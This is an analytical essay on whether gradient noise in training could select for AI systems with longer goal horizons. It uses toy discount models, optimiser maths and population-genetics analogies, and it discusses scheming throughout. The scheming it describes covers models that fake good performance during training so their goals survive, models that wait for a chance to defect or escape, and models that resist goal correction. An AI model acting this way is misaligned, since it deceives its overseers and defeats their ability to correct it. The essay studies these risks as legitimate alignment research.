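# Gradient noise and the selection of longer goal horizons in AI training

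## Why a longer goal horizon might earn slightly more reward in training

Developers train an AI system through a long series of small updates to its internal numbers, each meant to improve its score slightly. Some writers on AI safety argue that this process could lengthen the system's goal horizon, which is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend. A system "cares about" an outcome, in this sense, when the prospect of that outcome affects what it does. They reason that a system with long-term goals has a reason to do well in training, because doing well keeps those goals intact until it has a chance to act on them. Such a system may then score slightly better than one that cares only about the current task. The advantage could be very small, though, and the updates are noisy. Over many thousands of updates, the advantage might add up, or the noise might outweigh it and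 the horizon might drift at random.

### How training changes a model

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. For a language model, the loss is roughly a measure of how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next in a text. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. The learning rate controls the size of each step.

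A gradient is local, so it gives information about the effects of tiny changes to the current weights but not about very different networks that would score far better.

Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the average gradient of a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch. Over many samples, these estimates average out to the gradient over all the data, but on any one step the estimate differs from it. This difference is minibatch noise. Its typical size falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it. Most practitioners now use descendants of SGD such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight but still use minibatches and so have the same noise in their gradients.

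Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers or carries out tasks and some process gives each attempt a numerical reward. In policy-gradient methods, a standard family, the model assigns probabilities to its possible actions and samples some of them, and the update raises the probability of the sampled actions in proportion to the reward. The average update points along the expected value of R·∇log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the model gave to action a and R is the reward that followed. Practical versions are more complicated but follow the same principle.

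*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, defines a "cognitive pattern" as any computation inside a model that influences its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, and this applies to goal horizons too. If a long and a short horizon lead to the same actions with the same amount of computation, they earn the same reward, so reward doesn't push the gradient toward either.

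### Episodes and goals that outlast them

An episode is the stretch of time over which the training signal responds to the consequences of an action. Carlsmith (2023) calls this the "incentivized episode" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good motives during training to gain power. The term distinguishes it from the unit that developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. If training runs from January to July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action. The incentivized episode may be much shorter than that, and its length can't be inferred from what developers call an episode.

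Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an agent that each day, treated as one episode, either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. Under plain policy-gradient training, the agent learns to take the 1 unit, because the update for Monday's action uses Monday's reward, while the 10 units count as reward for Tuesday's action. But in 2020 experiments that Carlsmith reports, Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained with Q-learning, a different reinforcement-learning method, sometimes learned to give the 10 units away, even in a version that ignores reward from later episodes. The gap is plainer in language models, where treating each word prediction as an episode would misdescribe the incentives, because the usual architecture lets the gradient reinforce computation that also helps predict later words.

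A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the episode ends. Suppose developers train a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. It could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals may produce the same behaviour during the episode, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the gradient.

Training never directly selects for goals that extend beyond the episode, but a model with such a goal might still score better for indirect reasons. In one of Carlsmith's examples, "coins over all time" may be simpler to represent than "coins in the next ten minutes", which would leave more capacity for finding coins. In another, a company gives short-term rewards for whatever looks likely to raise its long-term profit. If its judges are good enough, the best-scoring model could be one that actually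 pursues long-term profit. Writers on scheming worry about a different route, which depends on the model knowing that it is in training.

### The training-gaming route

Training-gaming means deliberately aiming at whatever the training process rewards. It requires situational awareness, by which Carlsmith means that the model understands that it is a model in training and what the process rewards. Scheming is training-gaming to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith's gut estimate was a roughly 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human model trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied long tasks.

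In Carlsmith's main example, developers are training an AI to help with science. Before it understands its situation, it learns a slightly wrong goal, which is to satisfy its curiosity within the episode. The model loses some reward whenever an interesting question distracts it from the useful one. Once it becomes situationally aware, further updates could recover this reward by replacing the curiosity with the goal the developers intended, or with a desire for reward itself. They could also keep the curiosity and lengthen its horizon. A model that wants to satisfy its curiosity over years, and that expects training to change its goals if it scores badly, has a reason to put curiosity aside for now and get all the reward it can. The longer horizon therefore raises its score.

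The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2022), made a version of this argument earlier in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He imagines a model that wants gold coins but recognises them imperfectly. By the time it understands training, it knows more about what the developers want than its crude coin-seeking uses, so it earns less reward than it could. If the model wanted coins for ever, he argues, it would immediately use everything it knows, since doing what the developers want now would be the way to get coins later. He considers this a short and simple modification that would greatly improve performance. Robert Kirk, commenting under the post, was not convinced that it is simple, because the model must already be able to plan over the long term and some goals may be tied to a moment in the task, such as a habit of wrapping up when time runs short.

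The jump in performance that Hubinger describes is at the high end of the range of possible gains. A gaming model has to use computation to work out that good scores serve its distant aim and to watch for a chance to defect, and Carlsmith thinks this may substantially reduce its performance. The possible gain also shrinks as the model's ordinary goals come to fit the reward. A model that misses 2% of the available reward because of its curiosity can gain at most that 2% by gaming.

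A model can also get this extra reward without a long horizon. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes two other kinds of model that could score as well as schemers: models that want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake, and models with a patchwork of narrow motives that happen to fit the training tasks. A longer horizon would not raise the score of either. The case for selection of longer horizons therefore applies to a model that is situationally aware, still has a somewhat wrong goal, and has not yet found another way to close the gap in reward.

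### Long horizons that arise for other reasons

A model could also develop long-term goals without training-gaming, and Carlsmith thinks this is the story behind most accounts of scheming. The coin-collecting model might acquire the goal of getting coins over all time before it knows that other episodes exist. Goals may simply come without time limits, so a model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care afterwards whether someone solves it. A model might also measure time in steps or words produced, and a limit learned in those units need not correspond to any calendar limit. In this story, the model starts gaming training later, once it understands training well enough to realise that good scores serve a goal it already has.

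The reward slope is the change in expected training reward per small increase in the goal horizon. It plays no part in producing the long horizon here, and it may well be negative before any gaming begins. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century. The model would lose reward for this, and developers can deliberately set up such temptations and train against them. This method is less reliable once a model has situational awareness, because a schemer might resist the temptation for strategic reasons.

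Both explanations can be true. A long-term drive may arise by chance among many others and cause a little gaming, and each later update can then strengthen a mechanism that already works. Something like this may have happened in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning increased scheming in three test environments although the training did not reward scheming.

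Gradient noise affects these explanations differently. If a long horizon arises for reasons unrelated to reward, the reward gradient isn't needed to explain it. But if it arises because it raises reward, the gradient has to lengthen the horizon from within the episode all the way to the payoff, and for much of that distance the model gives the payoff almost no weight.

### A toy model of the reward slope

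A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. It starts from Carlsmith's observation about patience. He imagines a model with ten-minute episodes that cares about coins for the next six months and cannot escape human control for at least a year. This model has a beyond-episode goal but no reason to scheme for the sake of escape.

Let a payoff of size V lie K episodes ahead. The payoff might be escape, or it might be release to users: an AI that seeks long-run power, on the account in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, plays along in training to reach deployment, where more resources are at stake. The model multiplies the value of an outcome by a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1, for each episode of delay, so the payoff is worth V·g^K to it today. Gaming has a cost c, the satisfaction of its present goal that the model gives up. When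 V·g^K is well above c the model nearly always games, when it is well below c the model seldom does, and in between it sometimes does. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, gives the probability p of gaming:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (V·g^K − c) / s

The softness parameter s controls how gradual the switch is. If gaming earns b units of extra reward, expected reward is a constant plus b·p. The reward slope is the derivative of that with respect to g. The logistic curve has derivative p(1−p), and x has derivative V·K·g^(K−1)/s, so by the chain rule

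reward slope = b · (V/s) · p(1−p) · K·g^(K−1)

With b, V and s held fixed, the slope is proportional to p(1−p)·K·g^(K−1). The factor p(1−p) peaks at one quarter, when the model games half the time, and is close to zero when the model games almost never or almost always. The factor K·g^(K−1) measures how much a small increase in patience raises the present value of a distant payoff. The table uses K = 1000, V = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.25.

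| Discount factor g | Delay that halves an outcome's value | K·g^(K−1) | Probability of gaming | Reward gained by raising g by 0.0001, as a share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 episodes | 2×10^-43 | 1.8% | 4×10^-48 |
| 0.99 | 69 episodes | 0.044 | 1.8% | 9×10^-7 |
| 0.999 | 693 episodes | 368 | 60% | 0.11 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 episodes | 905 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The slope is negligible when a model's horizon is short and large when it is near the horizon the model needs to game. Raising g from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the model ten times as patient but increases its chance of gaming by only about one in 100,000. Raising g from 0.998 to 0.999 increases that chance from about 8% to 60%. Past that point the slope falls again because the model already games nearly every time.

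These numbers can change a lot with the details. The 1.8% at the top of the table comes from the softness, which makes the model occasionally game even when it gains nothing by doing so. Cutting s to 0.05 reduces the slope at short horizons by a further factor of more than a million. The scale on which training adjusts the horizon matters less. If training adjusts the logarithm of the horizon instead of g, the gap between the rows for 0.99 and 0.999 narrows tenfold but is still enormous.

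The delay K matters a great deal. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, points out that a model that became situationally aware during its initial training on text should expect a lot more training before oversight weakens, which argues for a large K. If K were 10, the factor K·g^(K−1) would be 3.9 at g = 0.9, so even an impatient model would have a usable slope. Carlsmith considers near payoffs, such as better chances to indulge curiosity in later training episodes, but doubts that those episodes will usually offer much more than the present one.

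A very large V could make gaming worthwhile at a much lower g. Carlsmith describes a model that expects at most a dozen paperclips if it pursues them during training and 10^70 if it ever takes over, and that values each paperclip equally. If we add discounting to this example and put the payoff 1000 episodes away, gaming becomes worthwhile at about g = 0.85. So the flat region in the table applies to models with modest ambitions.

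The calculation assumes a smooth discount function, so that a small change in the weights slightly changes how steeply the model discounts the future. Carlsmith doubts that SGD can reach scheming through such small changes.

The reward slope gives the horizon a steady push, which is the average, non-random part of the updates along the direction that lengthens it. Minibatch noise adds a random change at every step. Whether a push as small as those in the upper rows of the table has any effect depends on the regime. In the selection-dominated regime, the push determines where the horizon ends up. In the drift-dominated regime, noise determines it, and the horizon changes at random, much as a gene variant that doesn't affect survival becomes more or less common by chance, which population geneticists call drift. In the frozen regime, neither the push nor the noise moves the horizon appreciably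 before training ends.

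## The case for selection: a small steady push adds up

Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for a model to earn less reward than it could. He compares a firm that fires anybody who falls behind on profits with one where the staff drink martinis at lunch and keep their jobs. He admits that he can't define the term much more precisely than this. Several of his arguments about scheming rest on small differences in reward, so their strength depends on how much slack there is. He suggests that developers might reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

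A simple model of gradient noise, used here as an illustration and not taken from Carlsmith, supports the same conclusion. In this model, training can separate smaller and smaller advantages from noise as samples accumulate, so a long enough run selects for even a very small advantage.

### The horizon as a single number

Let h be a number inside the model that sets its goal horizon, such as the discount factor g in the toy model. Each update changes h by the learning rate η times an estimate of the reward slope. Write s for the true slope (in the toy model this letter stood for softness), σ² for the variance of an estimate from a single sample, and B for the number of samples in a batch. An average of B independent estimates has variance σ²/B, so

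change in h at one update = η · (s + noise), where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ²/B

This is a one-number version of a standard description of SGD. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) describes each step as the learning rate times the full gradient plus Gaussian noise, whose covariance is inversely proportional to the batch size.

After T updates, the steady parts have added up to η·T·s. The noise parts partly cancel, because some are positive and some negative. Variances of independent random numbers add, so the total noise has variance T·η²·σ²/B, and its typical size is the square root of that, η·σ·√(T/B). Dividing the push by the noise gives

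η·T·s / (η·σ·√(T/B)) = s·√(T·B) / σ = s·√N / σ

where N = T·B is the total number of samples in the run. The push is larger than the noise once N exceeds (σ/s)².

The learning rate cancels out of the ratio because it multiplies the push and the noise equally. The batch size matters only through N, the total number of samples, so 800 updates of 4,096 samples give the same ratio as 3,200 updates of 1,024. The cancellation requires a constant learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the run, as in some schedules, the late updates count for less, and the ratio equals what a constant rate would give with three quarters of the samples.

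The same growth rates appear in a more general setting. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) prove that the average gradient's contribution to a whole network's predictions can grow in proportion to training time, while the contribution of minibatch noise grows no faster than the square root of training time.

### How small an advantage can win

(σ/s)² is the noise scale of this direction. Researchers normally compare the noise scale with the batch size to judge whether a single update points roughly the right way. For a trait that accumulates across updates, the relevant comparison is with the total number of samples in the run.

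Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) provide realistic run sizes in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on maths problems for 800 updates, with 4 to 4,096 attempts per update, and a slightly larger model on command-line tasks for 200 updates. They did not measure goal horizons. The last column of the table applies the formula to their run sizes, counting each attempt as one sample.

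| Run | Updates | Attempts per update | Total attempts | Value of s/σ at which push equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smallest batch | 800 | 4 | 3,200 | 1.8×10^-2 |
| Maths, largest batch | 800 | 4,096 | 3.3 million | 5.5×10^-4 |
| Command-line tasks, largest batch | 200 | 2,048 | 0.41 million | 1.6×10^-3 |

Suppose the slope is a thousandth of the single-sample noise. One update of 4,096 samples then lengthens the horizon only about 52.6% of the time. After 800 such updates, the total push is 1.8 times the total noise, and the horizon has about a 96% chance of being longer than it was at the start.

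Litman and Guo derive a rule for single updates that shows how much the accumulation adds. Under this rule, changing a weight is worthwhile only when its squared average gradient in the batch exceeds the variance divided by one less than the batch size. For a batch of 4,096, the cutoff is an s/σ of about 1/64, 28 times the value in the table. Ordinary optimisers make every update without applying such a test, so a slope far too small to see in one batch can still add up over many.

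The toy discount model from the previous section illustrates what the threshold means for goal horizons. Its slope is a product of several factors, including K·g^(K−1), which depends on how far ahead the payoff lies. With σ and all the other factors set to 1, the slope at g = 0.99 is 0.044, and the push matches the noise after about 530 samples. At g = 0.9, the slope is 2×10^-43, and matching the noise takes more than 10^85 samples, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

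Setting the other factors to 1 gives a low estimate of the samples required. If gaming recovers only 2% of the reward, and the remaining factors take their values from the earlier table, the requirement at g = 0.99 rises to about 29 million samples, which is nine times the largest maths run but hardly out of reach.

The figure for g = 0.9 is less solid than it looks, because it holds the noise fixed while the signal collapses. That is reasonable if the weights that set the horizon also do a great deal of other work, since the other work supplies the noise. But suppose that a weight affects nothing except the choice of whether to game. A policy-gradient update is proportional to the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability, so when a change in g barely alters that probability, every sample's update is tiny and the noise shrinks along with the slope. Working through the toy model under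 this assumption, with R for the typical size of the reward, gives

s/σ ≈ (b/R) · √(p(1−p))

The factor K·g^(K−1) has dropped out. With b at 2% of R and the toy model's 1.8% chance of gaming for an impatient model, about 140,000 samples would be enough at any short horizon, even g = 0.9. A real network presumably falls between these two extremes, depending on how much of the noise comes from a weight's other functions.

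### Moving far enough to matter

In that last case the accumulated push far exceeds the noise, but the horizon still doesn't change. The slope at g = 0.9 is about 10^-45, so plain SGD wouldn't move g noticeably in any run of realistic length. The ratio s·√N/σ compares how far the push moves g with how far the noise does, and both distances can be far too short to affect behaviour.

The case for selection therefore also requires a push large enough to meaningfully change the model's behavior. Let Δ be the smallest change in h that would do so. Selection determines the horizon only if the push, η·T·s, exceeds both the noise and Δ. If the noise exceeds both the push and Δ, the trait is in the drift-dominated regime. If the push and the noise are both smaller than Δ, the trait is frozen.

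The learning rate cancelled out of the ratio of push to noise, but it affects how far g moves. When the toy model starts at g = 0.99, with the other factors set to 1, and trains for 800 updates of 4,096 samples, the push is 79 times the noise. But with a learning rate of 10^-6, the push moves g by only 3.5×10^-5. That is less than a two-hundredth of the 0.008 needed to reach g = 0.998, where the model would game about 8% of the time. At a constant slope, the learning rate would have to be above roughly 2×10^-4 for the run to cover that distance.

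Batch size also affects how far training moves the model. A single update on all 3.3 million samples would have the same ratio of push to noise as 800 smaller ones, but it would be one step instead of 800. Developers usually compensate for this by adjusting the learning rate. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) describes the standard rule for SGD, which is to divide the learning rate by c when the batch shrinks by a factor of c. Smaller batches then mean more steps, each proportionally shorter, so the total distance for a given number of samples stays the same. Where developers follow this rule, batch size again matters only through N.

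### The same calculation for Adam

The Adam optimiser (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The steps therefore don't depend on the gradient's overall scale, and would be the same if every gradient for a weight were a thousand times smaller. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) leaves out the running averages to get a rough form of the rule, in which each step is the learning rate times the batch gradient divided by its root-mean-square size.

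For the horizon, the batch gradient has mean s and mean square s² + σ²/B. Call the square root of this mean square D. Adam then replaces the learning rate η by η/D, and after T updates

push = η·T·s/D, noise = η·σ·√(T/B)/D

The factor D cancels, as the learning rate did, so the ratio is still s·√N/σ and Adam does not make a weak slope any easier to tell from noise.

Dividing by D does change how far the horizon moves. When the slope is tiny, nearly all of D is noise, so D is close to σ/√B. The noise then moves h by about η·√T, whatever the value of σ, and the push moves it by η·√T times the ratio s·√N/σ. Under SGD, a weight whose gradients are a million times smaller than its neighbour's moves a million times less, but under Adam noise moves the two about equally far.

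The running averages change individual steps more than the total distance. With Kingma and Ba's default setting, the average gives the newest gradient a tenth of the weight and reduces the weight of older ones by a tenth at each update. When noise dominates, a single step is then only about a quarter of the learning rate. But each gradient keeps influencing later steps, with weights that sum to one, so consecutive steps tend to point the same way and the distance after many updates is still about η·√T.

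Some practical evidence suggests that Adam behaves like this. If noise dominates and the batch shrinks by a factor of c, keeping the total movement constant means dividing the learning rate by √c instead of c. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) derives the same square-root rule for the noisy case and finds that the linear rule applies when signal dominates. The 2021 work on batch size-invariance compared the two rules for Adam on 16 video games, and the square-root rule did clearly better. The square-root rule may hold only approximately, since Adam by default averages squared gradients over about a thousand updates and lags behind quick changes in the noise.

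So Adam makes the frozen regime rarer, which helps the case for selection wherever the ratio already favours the push, but the regime can still occur. With a learning rate of 10^-6, which Wei and colleagues used for their model, η·√T is only 2.8×10^-5 after 800 updates. If a single weight held the discount factor, noise would hardly move it.

A horizon that depends on many weights can move much further. Suppose that h is the sum of 10,000 weights and that the push on each one is a tenth of its noise, too small to detect in any single weight. The pushes all point the same way, so they add up to 0.028, more than three times the distance of 0.008 in the example above. If the noise is independent from one weight to the next, it adds up to only 0.0028, a tenth of the total push. But if the weights share most of their noise, spreading the horizon over more of them helps little.

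Adam's rescaling also has a limit. Its denominator includes a small constant, ε, which Kingma and Ba set to 10^-8. As *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) explains, this term keeps the denominator from getting very small, and the usual rule adds the same value for every weight. A weight whose typical gradient is well below ε therefore takes steps much shorter than the learning rate. In the toy model, the weight that only sets the horizon has gradients of around 10^-43 at g = 0.9, so it would stay frozen under Adam too.

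### What the argument assumes

The derivation multiplies a single slope by the number of updates, so it is valid only if the slope keeps the same sign and roughly the same size throughout training. If the slope changed sign halfway through a run, the two halves would cancel, however many samples each contained. In the toy model, the slope stays positive but becomes thousands of times steeper as g rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

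The noise must be independent from one update to the next for its variance to grow in proportion to T. If each update's noise had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous update's, the variance would grow 19 times as fast, and the run would have a nineteenth as many effective samples.

Reusing data also breaks independence. Wei and colleagues drew their 3.3 million attempts from just 10,000 maths problems. At 16 attempts per problem in each batch, the run would go through the whole set about 20 times. If some quirk of those problems happens to favour a longer horizon, it does so on every pass, and the effect accumulates as a real slope would. For the part of the noise that comes from the choice of problems, the effective number of samples never rises above 10,000, so the smallest detectable s/σ is 0.01 instead of 5.5×10^-4. In Litman and Guo's theorem, the accidental push likewise shrinks with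 the square root of the number of distinct training examples, and further passes over the same examples don't reduce it.

Some errors in the gradient don't average out. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, trains a second network called the critic to predict reward, and uses its predictions to make the gradient less noisy. Wei and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic also shifts the average gradient away from the true one, and that larger batches don't correct this. A shift along the horizon direction would add up over a run as s does, and if s is tiny, the shift could easily be larger.

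The formula also assumes that the noise has finite variance. Xie and colleagues found that minibatch noise in small image networks was roughly Gaussian at batch sizes above 16. Other researchers have reported heavier tails, meaning that extreme gradients are far more common than under a Gaussian, and *Coordinatewise Epsilon for Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* cites such reports for recent language-model training. If the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, the push still eventually overtakes the noise, but it takes more samples. For one such distribution, in which the noise grows as N^(2/3), the threshold rises from (σ/s)² to (σ/s)³. A slope a thousandth the size of the noise would then need a billion samples instead of a million.

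Finally, small pushes add up only if their sum is retained. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that small improvements build up only in a system with memory, and illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take around 10^25 years to hit the right phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter would cut that to about ten minutes. If the correct wheels slip too often, the search becomes effectively random again. In the one-number model, h is the memory, because it holds the sum of every past update. Any restoring pull gradually erases that memory. AdamW, the version of Adam that Wei and colleagues used on their language models, includes such a pull through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

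## The case for drift: noise decides where the horizon ends up

The case for selection assumes that a model keeps the whole sum of its past pushes. Weight decay, which adds only one term to the one-number model, breaks that assumption because old pushes fade while new noise keeps arriving. The ratio of push to noise then stops growing, so noise outweighs a small enough slope however long training lasts.

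### A horizon with a restoring pull

Measure h from the value towards which the pull draws it, and let λ be the strength of the pull. Each update becomes

change in h at one update = η · (s − λ·h + noise)

The average stops moving when the push and the pull balance, which happens at h = s/λ. The noise settles too. Each update multiplies the existing spread by (1 − ηλ) and adds fresh noise of variance η²σ²/B, so the settled variance V satisfies V = (1 − ηλ)²·V + η²σ²/B. Because ηλ is tiny, (1 − ηλ)² is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ, which gives

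V ≈ ησ²/(2λB)

Dividing the average by the square root of the variance gives the settled ratio of push to noise:

(s/λ) / √V = (s/σ) · √(2B/(ηλ))

Without the pull, the ratio was s·√N/σ and grew with every sample. The constant 2B/(ηλ) has now replaced N.

This happens because old updates fade. After k further steps, the pull has shrunk an update to about e^(−kηλ) of its original size, so about 37% remains after 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the memory length. A run much shorter than its memory length has nearly the same push-to-noise ratio as it would without the pull. A run as long as its memory length has the same ratio as a pull-free run with 92% as many samples. For a run ten times its memory length, the figure is 20%.

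Wang and Aitchison (2024) showed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates, with a memory of 1/(ηλ) steps.

### How long the memory lasts

In reinforcement learning, the memory is usually far longer than the run. Wei and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^-6, which with a weight decay of 0.01 gives a memory of 10^8 updates. Over a run of 800 updates, weight decay erases less than a thousandth of one percent of the first push, so small pushes add up as the case for selection requires.

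In pretraining, by contrast, the memory can be comparable with the length of the run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) report in *Straight to Zero* that developers of language models typically set weight decay to 0.1. Wang and Aitchison trained a small language model of 124 million weights with a learning rate that fell from 6×10^-4 to 6×10^-5. Together these settings give a memory of about 17,000 updates at the start and 170,000 at the end, and a pretraining run might last 100,000 updates.

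Suppose training continued forever at the higher of those learning rates, with batches of 4,096 attempts. The constant 2B/(ηλ) would be about 137 million samples. In the toy discount model, with gaming worth 2% of the reward, a model with g = 0.99 needs 29 million samples for the push to match the noise, so selection could still outweigh the noise. At g = 0.98, where an outcome loses half its value in 34 episodes instead of 69, it needs about 2×10^16 samples. The push would then settle at less than a ten-thousandth of the noise, however long training continued.

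But weight decay affects the horizon only if shrinking the weights changes it. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall length of the weights feeding into them, so that only their direction matters. The fading still happens in these networks, because when decay shortens the weights, each new update turns them further, and newer directions gradually replace the old one. Wang and Aitchison proved that, in a network where only direction matters, the schedule of ηλ and the size of the first step relative to the starting weights determine the whole course of AdamW training.

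How developers choose the weight decay matters more. Wang and Aitchison found that the best memory length, measured in passes over the data, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, so the best weight decay falls. Developers who follow this rule lengthen the memory roughly in proportion to the length of the run, which raises the limit on accumulation. The common practice of leaving weight decay at 0.1 does not lengthen the memory in this way.

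### The noise as a temperature

A similar balance holds for reward curves of any shape. Let L(h) be the loss, meaning minus the expected reward plus whatever penalty produces the pull, and let P(h) be the probability of finding the horizon at h late in a long run. The steady push carries probability downhill, at a rate −η·L′·P. Noise spreads it from crowded values of h to emptier ones, at a rate −(η²σ²/2B)·P′. Once the distribution has stopped changing, the two flows cancel, so P′/P = −L′/τ, and therefore

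P(h) ∝ exp(−L(h)/τ), where τ = ησ²/(2B)

Physicists use the same formula for a system in contact with a heat bath, where τ corresponds to temperature. If L is −s·h + λh²/2, the formula gives a normal distribution with mean s/λ and variance τ/λ, which matches the results above.

Suppose a long horizon earns ΔR more reward than a short one. At equilibrium, the odds in favour of the long horizon are exp(ΔR/τ), where τ is the temperature. The odds are 22,000 to 1 when ΔR is ten times τ and 1.1 to 1 when it is a tenth of τ. Drift therefore dominates when reward varies by much less than τ across the whole range of horizons.

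The toy model shows why the range matters. With a learning rate of 6×10^-4, batches of 4,096 and σ set to 1, the temperature is about 7×10^-8. If gaming is worth 0.02, the reward difference between the least and the most patient models is hundreds of thousands of times the temperature, so the long horizon eventually wins. But between g = 0.9 and g = 0.98 the reward changes by only 7×10^-12, a ten-thousandth of the temperature. Noise determines the horizon in that range, and a model that starts there must cross it before the large reward difference has any effect.

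Even with nothing pulling it back, plain SGD would need about 70 million updates to drift that far by chance, so the horizon is effectively fixed. Adam would need about 18,000 updates to cover the same distance, but more than six billion at a learning rate of 10^-6. If a single weight sets the horizon, drift could move it during pretraining but hardly at all during reinforcement learning.

The exponential formula depends on strong assumptions. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive it for networks where only the direction of the weights matters. They assume that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. Their temperature is ησ²/2, where σ² already includes the effect of batch size. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025)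 also treats the learning rate divided by the batch size as a temperature, provided that a stationary distribution exists.

If the noise varies with h, the horizon is most likely to end up where the noise is weakest, because it moves away from those values slowly. This could favour short horizons, where the noise in a weight that affects only gaming nearly vanishes.

Drift also doesn't make every horizon equally likely. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesises that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises the average loss minus the temperature times the entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread. At a high temperature, training would favour a horizon that many settings of the weights produce over one that few settings produce, even if the second earned slightly more reward.

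### Nearly neutral evolution

Population geneticists modelled selection and chance together in a similar way decades earlier. Each generation of a finite population inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so the frequency of a gene variant changes partly by chance. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (Dawson, 2017) gives the standard equation for a variant with frequency p and fitness advantage a. Per unit of time, the steady change in p is a·p(1−p), and the variance of the random change is γ·p(1−p). The factor γ is inversely proportional to the effective population size N_e, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same amount of drift.

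In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura used an equation of this kind to calculate the probability that a variant eventually takes over the population. For one new copy, in organisms that carry a single copy of each gene, the result is

probability of taking over = (1 − e^(−2a)) / (1 − e^(−2·N_e·a))

When N_e·a is well below 1, this is close to 1/N_e, the chance for a variant with no advantage, so selection has almost no effect even though the advantage is real. Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral theory on this fact in the 1970s, arguing that many mutations have such slight effects that they behave as neutral in small populations and come under selection only in large ones.

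Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, puts N_e at 10^4 to 10^5 for vertebrates and at least 10^8 for bacteria and other cells without a nucleus. With N_e = 10^4, a mutation with an advantage of one in 100,000 has N_e·a = 0.1 and is only 10% more likely to take over than a neutral one. With N_e = 10^8, the same mutation is 2,000 times more likely to take over than a neutral one.

Kim also gives the odds that a population ends up with the better of two variants instead of the worse. The odds are m·e^(2·N_e·a), where m is the ratio of the mutation rates in the two directions. The exponential has the same form as exp(ΔR/τ), with ΔR in place of a and 1/(2τ) = B/(ησ²) in place of N_e. A larger batch or a smaller learning rate therefore acts like a larger population. When N_e·a is small, the odds are close to m, much as the number of weight settings decides the outcome at a high temperature.

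Genetics also suggests why a goal might drift while behaviour does not. Kim divides an organism's traits into layers and argues that a lower layer can drift as long as its changes do not disturb the layer above. In training, rewards depend on behaviour, and a goal's horizon lies one layer below behaviour. Carlsmith reports a similar objection, which he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace. Once a model games its training, the content of its goal no longer affects what it does in training, so the goal might "float around" among those that motivate gaming. Its horizon could then lengthen freely, but it could not become too short to motivate gaming, because the model would start to lose reward.

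The same theory also gives a reason to doubt that drift sets the horizon. Kimura thought neutral theory probably had little relevance to the visible traits of organisms, as opposed to their genes. Kim points out that animals have efficient neural codes despite their small effective populations, and attributes this to how directly those codes affect survival. If the horizon directly affects reward, it belongs with such traits.

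The parallel with training is loose in other ways:

- A population holds many variants at once, and a variant that dies out is gone until mutation recreates it. SGD moves one model, whose horizon can slide back and forth without ever becoming fixed.
- Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, whereas the average gradient points towards higher reward.
- One batch supplies the noise for every weight, so a lucky batch for some unrelated skill can move the horizon too. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome can also spread together, but recombination keeps separating them.
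- Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life*, note that the link between population size and temperature assumes rare, independent mutations in a constant environment. SGD changes nearly every weight at every step, often on changing data.

### Is slack the same thing as temperature?

Carlsmith's slack, the room for a model to earn less reward than it could, resembles temperature. If the loss is bowl-shaped, noise keeps it above its minimum by an average of about τ/2 for each independent direction, so a higher temperature allows a larger shortfall. Carlsmith also uses slack much as the temperature test uses τ. When there is little slack, a model's reward shortfall is strong evidence that training will not produce it, but this evidence weakens as slack grows, and it becomes harder to predict which kind of model will emerge.

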